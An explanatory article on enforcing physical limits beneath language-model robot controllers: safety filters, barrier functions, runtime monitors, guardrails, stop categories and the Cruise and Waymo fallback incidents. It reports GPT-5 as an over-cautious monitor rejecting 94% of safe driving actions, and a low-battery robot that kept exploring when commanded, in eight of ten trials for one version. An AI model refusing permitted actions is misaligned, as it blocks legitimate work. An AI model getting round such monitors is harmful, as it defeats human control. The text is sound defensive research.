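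Pausing is safe for a robot's motors only in some postures, because a motor that holds up a weight needs current even when nothing moves. A robot arm overheated this way while Gemini 4 Argon worked out its next move. To avoid this, the arm has to put the load down or move to a position that takes less effort.

Wear does not fit the homeostatic model. A robot can recharge its battery or let a motor cool by resting it, but it cannot restore a worn gear. Its controller can only slow the damage, for example by avoiding heavy loads, and ask for maintenance before the part fails. Wear is more like a limited allowance that the robot uses up than a value it can keep within a range. Batteries lose capacity with age in a similar way, and Hogge and colleagues note that running a battery very low speeds up this loss.

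### Experiments with self-regulating robots

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that these models generally do not monitor any internal state and that existing tests of embodiment cover only interaction with the outside world. They propose simulated homeostatic tasks as a benchmark.

In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with a robot dog. Once a day, the large language model Qwen3-235B reads a record of what the robot did, sets new goals and adjusts the reward. A much smaller model on the robot then chooses each action in 0.15 seconds. Liu and colleagues created five versions with different personalities, each described in three sentences.

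In a simulator, all five versions ran out of charge on the first day. By the third day, all of them lasted the full 24 hours and finished with 72% to 100% of their charge. The language model had raised the charge level at which the Playful version stopped exploring, from 35% to 40%. For the Curious version, it added a limit based on distance from home, which a fixed threshold does not account for.

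Some of the improvement came from doing less. Resting rose from 14.5% to 49.8% of the Lazy version's actions, and exploring fell from 29.2% to 17.1% of the Playful version's. A robot can protect its battery by staying near the charger, so survival time means little without a measure of useful work.

The simulated battery was also much simpler than a real one. Each type of action used a fixed amount of charge, and the simulator did not model voltage sag, cold or ageing. The language model could learn from five flat batteries without damage, but a real drone might crash the first time its battery ran out. Liu and colleagues demonstrated autonomous charging on the real robot but did not repeat the three-day test there.

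Even the adjusted reward remained a preference. When Liu and colleagues gave a command to explore while the battery was low, the Playful version explored in eight of ten trials and the Working version in six.

*Bounded Adaptive Sensitivity Through Bio-Inspired Digital Hormone Regulation* (Zaidan, Jabeur and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated traffic-monitoring drone with three hormone-inspired numbers, each between 0 and 1, that represent stress, reward and contact with the operator. Heavy traffic, repeated emergencies and a low battery raise the stress number, which then slowly decays. Stress lowers the drone's sensitivity to events and reward raises it, but the sensitivity cannot move more than 20% from its starting value. Stress also strengthens the drone's response to emergencies by up to 30%.

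In the hardest scenario, the drone with hormones reached emergencies in 26.8 seconds on average, compared with 49.2 seconds for a similar drone with a fixed sensitivity. The paper's headline figure of 1.91 times faster comes from comparing it with a drone that had a lower fixed sensitivity and took 51.1 seconds. The emergency boost probably explains much of the gain, because removing parts of the design one at a time showed that the boost governed response time. Zaidan and colleagues credit the way the sensitivity adapts during a mission, but the sensitivity averaged only 3.5% below its starting value, and different fixed values made no measurable difference to response time.

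The design does little to regulate the battery. When charge falls below 40%, the stress number rises once, by 0.05, which changes the target sensitivity by only about 1%. Half of the stress increase decays in just over two minutes, while the battery keeps draining. Zaidan and colleagues claim no battery saving, and in the hardest scenario the drone with hormones used 75.0% of its charge, compared with 74.1% for the fixed-sensitivity version. To protect the battery, they kept a conventional rule that overrode every controller in the study and sent the drone back to base at 20% charge.

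## Where must physical limits be enforced?

The 20% battery rule in Zaidan and colleagues' simulated drone worked because it overrode every controller above it. Other physical limits need the same protection. A safety filter is a fast, simple component below the model that blocks or alters commands that would break a limit. The faster a bad command can do harm, the closer to the motors the filter must sit. A forgotten stove takes minutes to become dangerous, but a robot driving towards a person may leave less than a second to stop it.

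### How far a robot travels while the model thinks

Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections a second. The models that Berman and colleagues tested needed 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision even with extended reasoning switched off, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. GPT-6 Astra later averaged almost 40 seconds.

A wheeled robot doesn't fall over between decisions, but it keeps rolling. If it moves at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and then brakes at a steady rate *a*, the distance it needs to stop is:

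*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 1.5 m/s with braking of 3 m/s², the braking itself takes 0.375 m. The rest depends on what triggers the brakes.

| Trigger | Delay | Travel before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop running 83 times a second | 0.012 s | 0.02 m | 0.39 m |
| Fast model call | 2.5 s | 3.75 m | 4.1 m |
| Slower model call | 5 s | 7.5 m | 7.9 m |
| Model call with long reasoning | 40 s | 60 m | 60 m |

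The delay can double if a person steps out just after the camera takes an image, because the model has to finish processing that image before it receives one that shows the person.

A robot can compensate by driving slowly. If it must always be able to stop within 1 m, the control loop allows up to 2.4 m/s, the 2.5-second call 0.39 m/s, and the 40-second call 0.025 m/s. A fixed arm can hold still between movements, but during a movement, a gripper travelling at 0.5 m/s would cover 1.25 m in 2.5 seconds, which is further than many arms can reach.

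Faster models would shorten these distances, but even a model that answered instantly could lose its network connection or misjudge what it saw, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it walked a robot dog into a bin. The limit has to hold whatever the model answers, and when it doesn't answer at all.

### Checks in the harness

The highest layer for a hard limit is the harness, which receives every tool call before the robot moves. In Thea, Wang and colleagues put any rule that must not be left to the model in a hook, which the model can't skip.

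Thea's clearance check uses two readings for each movement of the base. Before the model chooses an action, the harness gives it the laser-scanned distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. After the model chooses, the hook takes a new reading, because the first may be several seconds old. On one of the robots, the longest single step the tool accepts is 0.8 m. If the model chooses that step forward but only 0.5 m is safe, the hook shortens it to 0.5 m. For longer trips, the hook blocks the call only if the robot has no safe direction to move in, so the navigation software still has to avoid obstacles along the way.

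This check happens before the movement, so it can't respond to a person who walks in halfway through. Wang and colleagues describe their safety work as an initial attempt and list force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, describe a more layered design, with five mechanisms between the agent and the motors. Suppose engineers connect a policy that gives joint angles in degrees to an arm that expects radians:

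1. A compatibility check runs before the task starts. It compares the policy's output format, sensor needs and control rate with what the arm supports, and refuses the task if it can't find a valid conversion.
2. An action bridge converts each command, including its units, coordinates and joint order. Without this step, a 30-degree turn would become 30 radians, or nearly five full rotations.
3. A component called SafetyGuard checks the converted command against limits on joint angle, workspace, speed and acceleration. It also rejects invalid numbers. If the bridge had a bug, SafetyGuard could still catch the five rotations.
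4. Heartbeat monitoring checks that the policy, the robot and the program running the task are all still responding. If one goes silent, the system cancels the task, so that the arm doesn't keep following old commands.
5. The arm's own controller enforces its built-in limits and emergency stop, even if all the software above it has failed.

The agent can store a lesson from each intervention, but it can't change the limits. SafetyGuard attaches a code to every command it blocks or alters, so the agent can later tell a safety stop from a failed grasp.

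That record matters because, according to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), failures in layered controllers usually come from poor coordination between the layers, such as unclear authority, rather than from either layer alone. For example, if a hook shortens a movement without reporting the change to the model, the model will plan its next step from the wrong position.

Liu and colleagues describe tests on real robots in which they sent incompatible settings and commands that broke the limits, and timed the emergency stop, but they report no results. They acknowledge a delay in their supervisor because it finds new work by reading a shared file at intervals. Such a supervisor can manage tasks, but a limit that has to act within milliseconds should be enforced elsewhere.

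Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, compared checking an action beforehand with monitoring it as it runs. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, their supervising layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. Other methods with a similar prior check did equally well, but they detected none of the violations that developed during an action. The layer's continuous monitoring detected 61.3% of these. When conditions drifted during a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%.

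These reductions are useful, but about one in 26 unauthorised actions still got through. A limit on collisions needs a check that runs inside the control loop and depends on as few judgements as possible.

### A speed limit that tightens near the wall

A control barrier function is a formula that such a check can use. From the robot's state *x*, which includes its position and speed, engineers calculate a number *h*(*x*) that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The safe set is every state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The filter accepts a command only if:

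d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. When *h* is large, the robot may approach the limit quickly. As *h* shrinks, the robot must approach more slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may go no further. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), where *h*(0) is its starting value. That curve approaches zero but never drops below it.

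Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall. Then *h* is its distance from the wall minus 0.3 m. If the robot drives towards the wall at speed *v*, d*h*/d*t* = −*v* and the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. The table uses α = 2 per second.

| Distance from wall | *h* | Highest speed towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.7 m | 3.4 m/s |
| 1.05 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
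| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s notices nothing until it is 1.05 m from the wall. From there the filter slows it down gradually.

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one requested. If the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and the policy commands 1.2 m/s towards it and 0.9 m/s along it, the filter cuts the first speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the second unchanged, so the robot slides along the wall instead of stopping. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which such filters ran beneath language-model planners without reducing task completion.

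α has to match the robot's braking ability. To follow the limit *v* = α*h*, the robot must slow down at a rate of α*v*, which is highest at the start. With α = 2 and a speed of 1.5 m/s, that rate is 3 m/s², the most the robot in this example can manage. With α = 6, the filter would start slowing the robot only 0.25 m before the line. The robot needs 0.375 m to stop, so it would end up 0.125 m over the line even though the formula is correct.

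Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in *h*:

*h* = distance from wall − 0.3 m − *v*² / (2*a*)

Now *h* reaches zero while the robot still has just enough room to stop. At 1.5 m/s, that happens 0.675 m from the wall. The only permitted command at that point is full braking, which keeps *h* at zero until the robot stops on the 0.3 m line. A safe command therefore always exists, as long as the brakes work as expected.

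### Handing control to a simpler controller

A barrier function requires a formula for how each command changes *h*. The formula is easy to derive for a wheeled base near a wall, but can be very hard to derive for a robot that has many joints and is touching objects. Runtime assurance uses a trusted monitor that switches from the complex controller to a simple, verified one when a limit is near, instead of correcting individual commands.

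The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that they could use high-performance controllers that nobody could fully verify. The complex controller normally runs the system. At every cycle, a monitor checks whether a simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over one cycle later. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the simple controller immediately.

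Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area, and the simple controller can brake at 4 m/s², which stops the drone in 12.5 m. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the drone can travel another 1 m before the next check, and its position estimate may be 2 m off. So the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the drone is at least 15.5 m from the edge. If it switched at 5 m, the drone would overshoot by 7.5 m, even if the simple controller worked perfectly.

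ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies this arrangement to aircraft. A safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround a complex function that the usual methods may not be able to verify. The argument for safety then rests mainly on the simpler monitor, switch and recovery functions, which need strong evidence of their own. How much evidence they need depends on the certification level.

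Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, put a similar safeguard beneath a language model that steers a mobile robot. In each planning cycle:

1. The language model proposes a short sequence of movements.
2. The safety layer calculates every position the robot could reach by following that plan, including the effects of noise. It bases this on recordings of the robot's past movements, so engineers don't need an exact physical model.
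3. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, the safety layer tries to adjust the plan.
4. If it can't find a safe adjustment within one time step, the robot falls back on its last safe plan, which includes a braking manoeuvre.
5. Otherwise the robot carries out only the first movement, and the cycle starts again.

The language model can propose any plan, because the safety layer checks each one before it reaches the motors. The calculated region is deliberately too large, so the safety layer will reject some plans that would have been safe. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this problem for safety layers in general. A layer that blocked every action would meet its safety guarantee, but the robot would do no work. The right action for the simple controller when it takes over depends on the machine, since a drone in flight can't just stop its motors.

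### Rules about forks and stoves

Limits on distance and speed address collisions, but a robot can also start a fire without touching anything it shouldn't. Turning on a microwave is safe with soup inside but dangerous with a fork, and turning on a stove is safe if someone later turns it off.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover every kind of limit, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. A check on the plan can detect a visit during rest hours before the robot moves. The robot needs current sensor data to tell that a corridor is badly lit and that it should slow down. Only a check during the movement can limit the arm's force while it hands over a glass of water. This is a good reason to check at several stages, but their stronger claim, that a safe design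 needs at least three independently certified layers, is less convincing because it depends on dividing the information into three stages.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard that turns household rules into short pieces of code. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the user's instruction, the current scene and each action the agent proposes. It doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings.

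At the start of a task, this model infers three types of timing rules from the instruction. A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out before turning on the microwave. An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps. An adjacency rule requires the follow-up to be the next action. Each rule records the action that triggers it, the required response and the number of steps allowed.

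Suppose a user asks the robot to turn on the stove and then slice an apple. The model might write an obligation to turn the stove off within two steps. The agent turns on the stove, picks up a knife and starts slicing. Before each action, the code checks this obligation against the list of recent actions. After two steps, it inserts "turn off the stove" into the plan, then lets the agent return to the apple.

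For hazards that depend on the scene, the model lists the visible objects with their condition and material. It then retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory that starts with eight examples. Relevance is weighted 60% on similarity to the proposed action and 40% on similarity to the wider situation. The model uses those cases to write a check, such as whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. If the check detects a hazard, the code blocks the action.

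The experiments used three agents in a simulated home. All three ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and the table gives their average results. ThinkSafe uses a model to check each action for harm, while AgentSpec uses rules that people write in advance.

| | No safeguard | ThinkSafe | AgentSpec | *RoboSafe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tasks carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 4.8% |
| Safe tasks completed | 96.2% | 24.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
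| Long tasks planned safely | 10.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% |

The main result in *RoboSafe* is a 36.8% reduction in risk compared with leading alternatives. This matches the drop from 7.6% with ThinkSafe to 4.8% with *RoboSafe*, a difference of only 2.8 percentage points. *RoboSafe* has a larger advantage on safe tasks. ThinkSafe blocked so many harmless actions that agents completed fewer than a quarter of these tasks, while *RoboSafe* lowered completion by about seven percentage points compared with no safeguard.

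The results on timing rules are much weaker. Even with *RoboSafe*, only 36.7% of the long tasks had a plan that met every timing requirement. Some of the other runs may have failed harmlessly, because the agents also struggled with the length of the tasks, but this safe-planning rate is still far too low to rely on when an agent controls a stove.

*RoboSafe* uses Python to apply each rule exactly as written, but a model has to infer the rule first. If the model doesn't identify the stove as a hazard, the code has nothing to check. *RoboSafe* also counts steps instead of seconds, so with 40-second model calls, two steps could take well over a minute. If the agent crashed after turning on the stove, it would propose no further actions, so a check that runs before each action would never run again. On a real robot, the harness would need a timer that starts when the stove turns on and runs independently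 of the agent. An automatic shut-off in the stove itself would be better because it doesn't depend on the robot.

*RoboSafe* includes only two demonstrations on a small real arm. In one, the safeguard stopped the arm after it had picked up a knife and was about to swing it. In the other, it stopped the arm before it dropped a wooden block on a figure lying below. The reported slowdown is small, from 0.13 seconds without a safeguard to 0.15 with it, but the measurement covers verification and execution, so it probably leaves out the model call that writes each check.

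### When the assumptions fail

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees hold only while their assumptions do. Hafez and colleagues explicitly assume that obstacles stay still during a run, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can always brake to a complete stop within a known number of steps. A home with children and a wet kitchen floor could violate all three assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues note that the guarantees of barrier functions also weaken when the surroundings stop matching the assumptions.

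Engineers can partly answer this objection with larger margins. The robot in the first example needed 0.39 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. The table adds one problem at a time.

| Added problem | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking to 1.5 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| The distance sensor reads 0.1 m too far | 0.87 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s until it stops | 1.88 m |

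The robot now needs almost five times as much room. If it slows to 0.5 m/s, it needs only 0.53 m, even with all three problems present. Speed is often the easiest factor to adjust because the robot controls it directly. For robots with limited sensors, Hafez and colleagues note that engineers can use top speed and braking distance to calculate how far ahead the robot must be able to detect an obstacle.

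A fixed margin can still be wrong, so the robot also needs to check whether the assumptions behind it hold. Bensalem and colleagues assign this check to the layer that reads current sensor data. It compares the surroundings with the conditions under which engineers established the guarantee, such as the lighting, the layout and which sensors work. In their care-home example, the robot skips a restricted room and drives more slowly in the dim corridor. When it finds that the furniture in another room has moved, it reports the change and requests a new plan.

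This adds another component that can fail. If the plan check, the surroundings check and the motion check each hold with 99% probability, all three hold at least 97% of the time (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2), even if their failures are related. If the surroundings check is only 90% reliable, the guaranteed minimum falls to 88%, and making the motion check perfect would raise it only to 89%. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good method for measuring these probabilities in language-model agents. Each step depends on earlier ones, which violates the usual statistical assumptions, and each new model requires new measurements.

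A safety filter can itself cause harm when its sensor is wrong, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. A filter that can override everything else needs independent sensors, and its corrections should be no stronger than the hazard requires. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the motion check on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model, so that one mistake is less likely to affect both.

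None of this justifies leaving the limits to the language model, which depends on the same cameras and brakes and adds its own delay and misjudgement. The limits closest to the motors rely on the fewest assumptions. A motor drive that caps the current also caps the force, without needing a camera, a map or a correct guess about what is in front of the robot.

Even a filter that works perfectly enforces only the limits engineers have written into it. If those limits cover only collisions, the filter may brake the robot at 3 m/s² to keep it off the wall. That braking tilts the surface of the coffee on the robot's tray by about 17 degrees, which is enough to spill a full cup on someone standing next to it.

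## What should a robot do when it cannot safely continue?

A robot needs a fallback, which is a behaviour it switches to when it cannot safely continue its task. A chatbot in that position can refuse the request or end its turn, and nothing around it changes. But when a robot's agent stops sending commands, a moving base may keep rolling, a raised arm keeps bearing its load and a hovering drone keeps draining its battery.

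### Refusal and recovery

Most guardrails, which are programs that screen a language model's output, label each output safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called ReGuard that also supplies a replacement action. Their main test uses a simulated car that moves at a constant 10 m/s and can steer but not brake. The car would reach an obstacle 26 m ahead in 2.6 seconds, about as long as one fast model call takes, so refusing to steer can mean hitting it.

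ReGuard scores each situation by how close the car will come to failure if it steers as well as possible from then on. Let ℓ be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, counted as negative once the car has crossed it. The value of a situation *s* is:

*V*(*s*) = max over steering policies of (min over future time of ℓ)

Suppose steering left keeps the car at least 2 m from everything, steering right brings it within 0.5 m of something, and going straight causes a crash. The value is the largest of these clearances, 2 m. If the agent proposes going straight, the guardrail steers left instead. If all three choices end in a crash, the value is negative and no guardrail can help, so the guardrail has to intervene before that point. The same scores determine when it intervenes and what it does.

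ReGuard is a small language model with about one billion parameters. It learned to estimate these scores from text descriptions of the scene, through trial and error in a simulator. The table shows how often the car reached its goal when each system did all the steering.

| Steering system | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
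| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5, now an old model, was far too cautious as a monitor. It rejected 94% of the actions after which a good driver could still have avoided a crash. ReGuard rejected only 1% of these actions, but when its own recovery was going to fail, it raised an alarm only 56% of the time.

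Pandya and colleagues also added ReGuard to three language-model drivers, where it took over only when it predicted a failure. They compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail that they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because its refusal ended the simulation before the crash, and it did not help more cars reach the goal.

Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped, even though one of the policies tested had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. LlamaGuard looked only one step ahead, so its alarm often came too late for any steering to work.

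In another test, ReGuard could only give spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver ignored advice that didn't seem urgent, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in its prompt, so this mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver. In a shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o.

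All these results come from simulators that reported each failure reliably, and ReGuard learned only one fixed definition of failure per task. A failure rate of 18.8% would be unacceptable on a road. The experiments give good reason to train the alarm and the recovery together, but they don't show when a real car should steer rather than brake.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Industrial machines have standard ways to stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the motor maker JVL summarises:

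- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The stop category affects where a robot arm ends up. According to the *Glossaries* of one robot manual, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path. It could then hit something beside that path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but requires working motors and control electronics. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 controller describes a category 1 stop in which the motors slow the arm for about one second before the controller cuts their power.

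A machine may keep moving after its power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warn people to stay clear while it coasts down. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a controller error can make the machine move again. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* page rules out Category 2 for shutdowns in dangerous situations.

Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off. This is safe for a typical factory arm, because its brakes lock without power, but a standing humanoid or a flying drone would start to fall. The table gives typical behaviour, although individual designs differ.

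| Body | Power cut | Motion frozen, power on | Link to remote model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes hold the joints, but some grippers drop their load | Holds its position, but motors may overheat or keep pressing on a person | Finish or stop the current movement, lower the load, then hold |
| Wheeled robot | Brakes or coasts, and may roll on a slope without a parking brake | Usually stable, but may block a doorway or road | Stop, or drive to a nearby waiting place using onboard sensors |
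| Humanoid | Collapses | Topples if its joints lock while it is off balance | Keep balancing on board, then sit or kneel before switching off |
| Multirotor drone | Falls | Hovers if "frozen" means holding position, tumbles if it means fixed rotor speeds | Hover, return or land under the onboard autopilot |

Freezing can be worse than collapsing for a humanoid. If a 1.7 m robot locks its joints and topples like a uniform pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, compared with 5.8 m/s for an object dropped from the same height. The balance controller therefore has to keep running until the robot is sitting or kneeling.

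A drone that loses power at 50 m hits the ground about 3.2 seconds later at 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Landing from that height at 1 m/s takes 50 seconds and uses 2.2 Wh at 160 W. A landing is therefore the closest thing a drone has to a category 1 stop, and its low-battery return must leave enough charge to land.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

The best-documented cases of fallbacks going wrong involve self-driving cars. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her. Cruise (2024) filed the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the crash with California's utilities regulator.

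After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay there, but after a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, it would pull over to the outermost lane. The software used the object's tracked position just before contact to locate the impact. The pedestrian was low on the ground, and only her raised leg was visible to the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The software recorded a side collision and selected the pullover response.

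The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this fallback shouldn't have required it to move. But its map had the edge of that lane labelled incorrectly. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then drove about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped because a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a separate fallback for mechanical problems. Without that fallback, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m), according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

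Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The software carried out its fallback as written, but that fallback was meant for a different kind of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of the driverless software and described an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

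The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, points out that the term only means a stable stopped state, which isn't necessarily the one with the lowest risk. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is certain, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. A short wait would have let them see the scene before the car moved.

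### The Waymo cars that waited

Two years later, Waymo's driverless cars had the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

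Waymo (2026) told the regulator that its cars coped for the first few hours. But at about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving autonomously after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other factors unrelated to dark signals.

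The delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stationary Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

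A help desk that can handle occasional requests from individual cars may still fail when many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, waits are short. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, so after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. These figures are illustrative because Waymo did not publish its staffing or request rates.

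Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer of them.

That change addresses dark signals, but other events can still strand many cars at once. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused service in the city after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

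### When the remote model doesn't answer

A robot whose planner runs in a data centre depends on remote help for every decision, not just the difficult ones. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the 2025 power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Such a robot therefore needs a fallback that works without a connection.

The robot first has to distinguish a slow answer from a lost link. It can do this with heartbeat monitoring, for example by exchanging a message with the remote service every half-second and treating the link as lost after three misses. The model call needs a separate, longer deadline, because a working link doesn't guarantee an answer. For GPT-6 Astra, even a 40-second deadline would cut off many normal answers.

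Before the robot sends a request with a 90-second deadline, it has to be able to wait that long safely. An arm can set down a heavy load first, and a wheeled robot can move out of a doorway. A drone has to keep hovering, so it needs enough spare charge for the wait.

Movement needs a much shorter timer. If a wheeled robot's body controller receives no fresh speed command for half a second, it should brake. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.75 m before it starts to brake. This timer has to run on the robot, where a failed planner or network can't disable it.

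Old commands can be as dangerous as missing ones. Suppose a robot sends an image of an empty corridor, the network stalls for 20 seconds, and the reply "move forward 0.8 m" arrives after someone has stepped in front of the robot. To avoid acting on such a reply, the robot can attach a time from its own clock to each image, require the reply to include that time, and reject any reply based on an image that is too old. The two computers' clocks don't need to agree, because the robot checks the image's age using only its own clock.

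How old an image can safely be depends on the command. If the corridor is clear for 2 m and a person may approach at 1.4 m/s, the image is reliable for only about 1.4 seconds. Even a fast model call takes longer than that, so a remote model can't safely command the movement unless the robot itself rechecks the corridor first. A goal such as "pick up cup 2" can stay valid for longer, because the local policy uses new images to carry it out.

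Commands also need unique numbers so that the robot can recognise and ignore duplicates. Otherwise, if the robot moves forward 0.8 m but its confirmation gets lost, the harness may resend the command and move the robot 1.6 m in total. Once the link returns, the robot should discard any queued movements and send a new image before it resumes.

An onboard backup can take over while the remote model is unavailable. It doesn't have to finish the original job, so a short script or a small local model may be enough to lower a cup, back out of a doorway, sit down or land. The harness can also prepare for a lost link by storing a reachable waiting place before each move. Only one controller should have authority at a time, so a remote model that reconnects should have to request control before sending commands.

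Engineers also need to plan for many robots switching to their fallbacks at once. During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. Warehouse robots that all returned to the same charging bay could cause a similar jam, even if each followed its fallback correctly.

### Choosing when the fault is uncertain

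Cruise ranked faults inside its cars by how much driving ability remained, and the worse the fault, the less driving the car had to do. With a minor fault, a car could finish its shift. With a more serious one, it had to return to base, pull over, or slow down while steering out of a dangerous place such as an intersection. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

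This works if the car identifies the fault correctly. When a robot can't identify the fault, a better choice is the fallback that gives an acceptable result under every explanation that is still plausible. For example, if a drone detects a problem but can't tell which of three faults caused it, it should choose a fallback that is acceptable for all three.

| Fallback | Satellite position is wrong | A motor is failing | Only the link is down |
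|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | May fly to the wrong place | May crash on the way | Works |
| Hover and wait | May drift into an obstacle | Adds strain to the motor | Works until the battery runs low |
| Land here | Works if the ground is clear, with some drift | Usually the best option | Works, but someone must collect the drone |

Landing is the only option with an acceptable result in all three columns when the drone is over an empty field, but it might be the worst option over a crowd or a lake. The choice therefore also depends on what is below the drone.

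The harm each possible mistake would cause matters as much as its probability. After a collision, let *p* be the probability that a person is under the car, *H* the harm of moving if so, and *B* the harm of blocking the lane. Moving has the lower expected harm only if *p* × *H* < *B*. If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the car should stay put unless *p* is below 0.01%. The Cruise car's mostly blocked lidar view could not have justified that much confidence that no one was underneath.

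A car stopped at a dark traffic signal does more harm the longer it blocks the road, and much more if an ambulance is waiting behind it. If the car's sensors show that the intersection is clear, it is reasonable to limit how long it waits for remote confirmation before crossing as it would at any four-way stop. A car that has just hit someone should stay where it is until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath, however long that takes.

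## Does a low battery or a threatened shutdown change how the model behaves?

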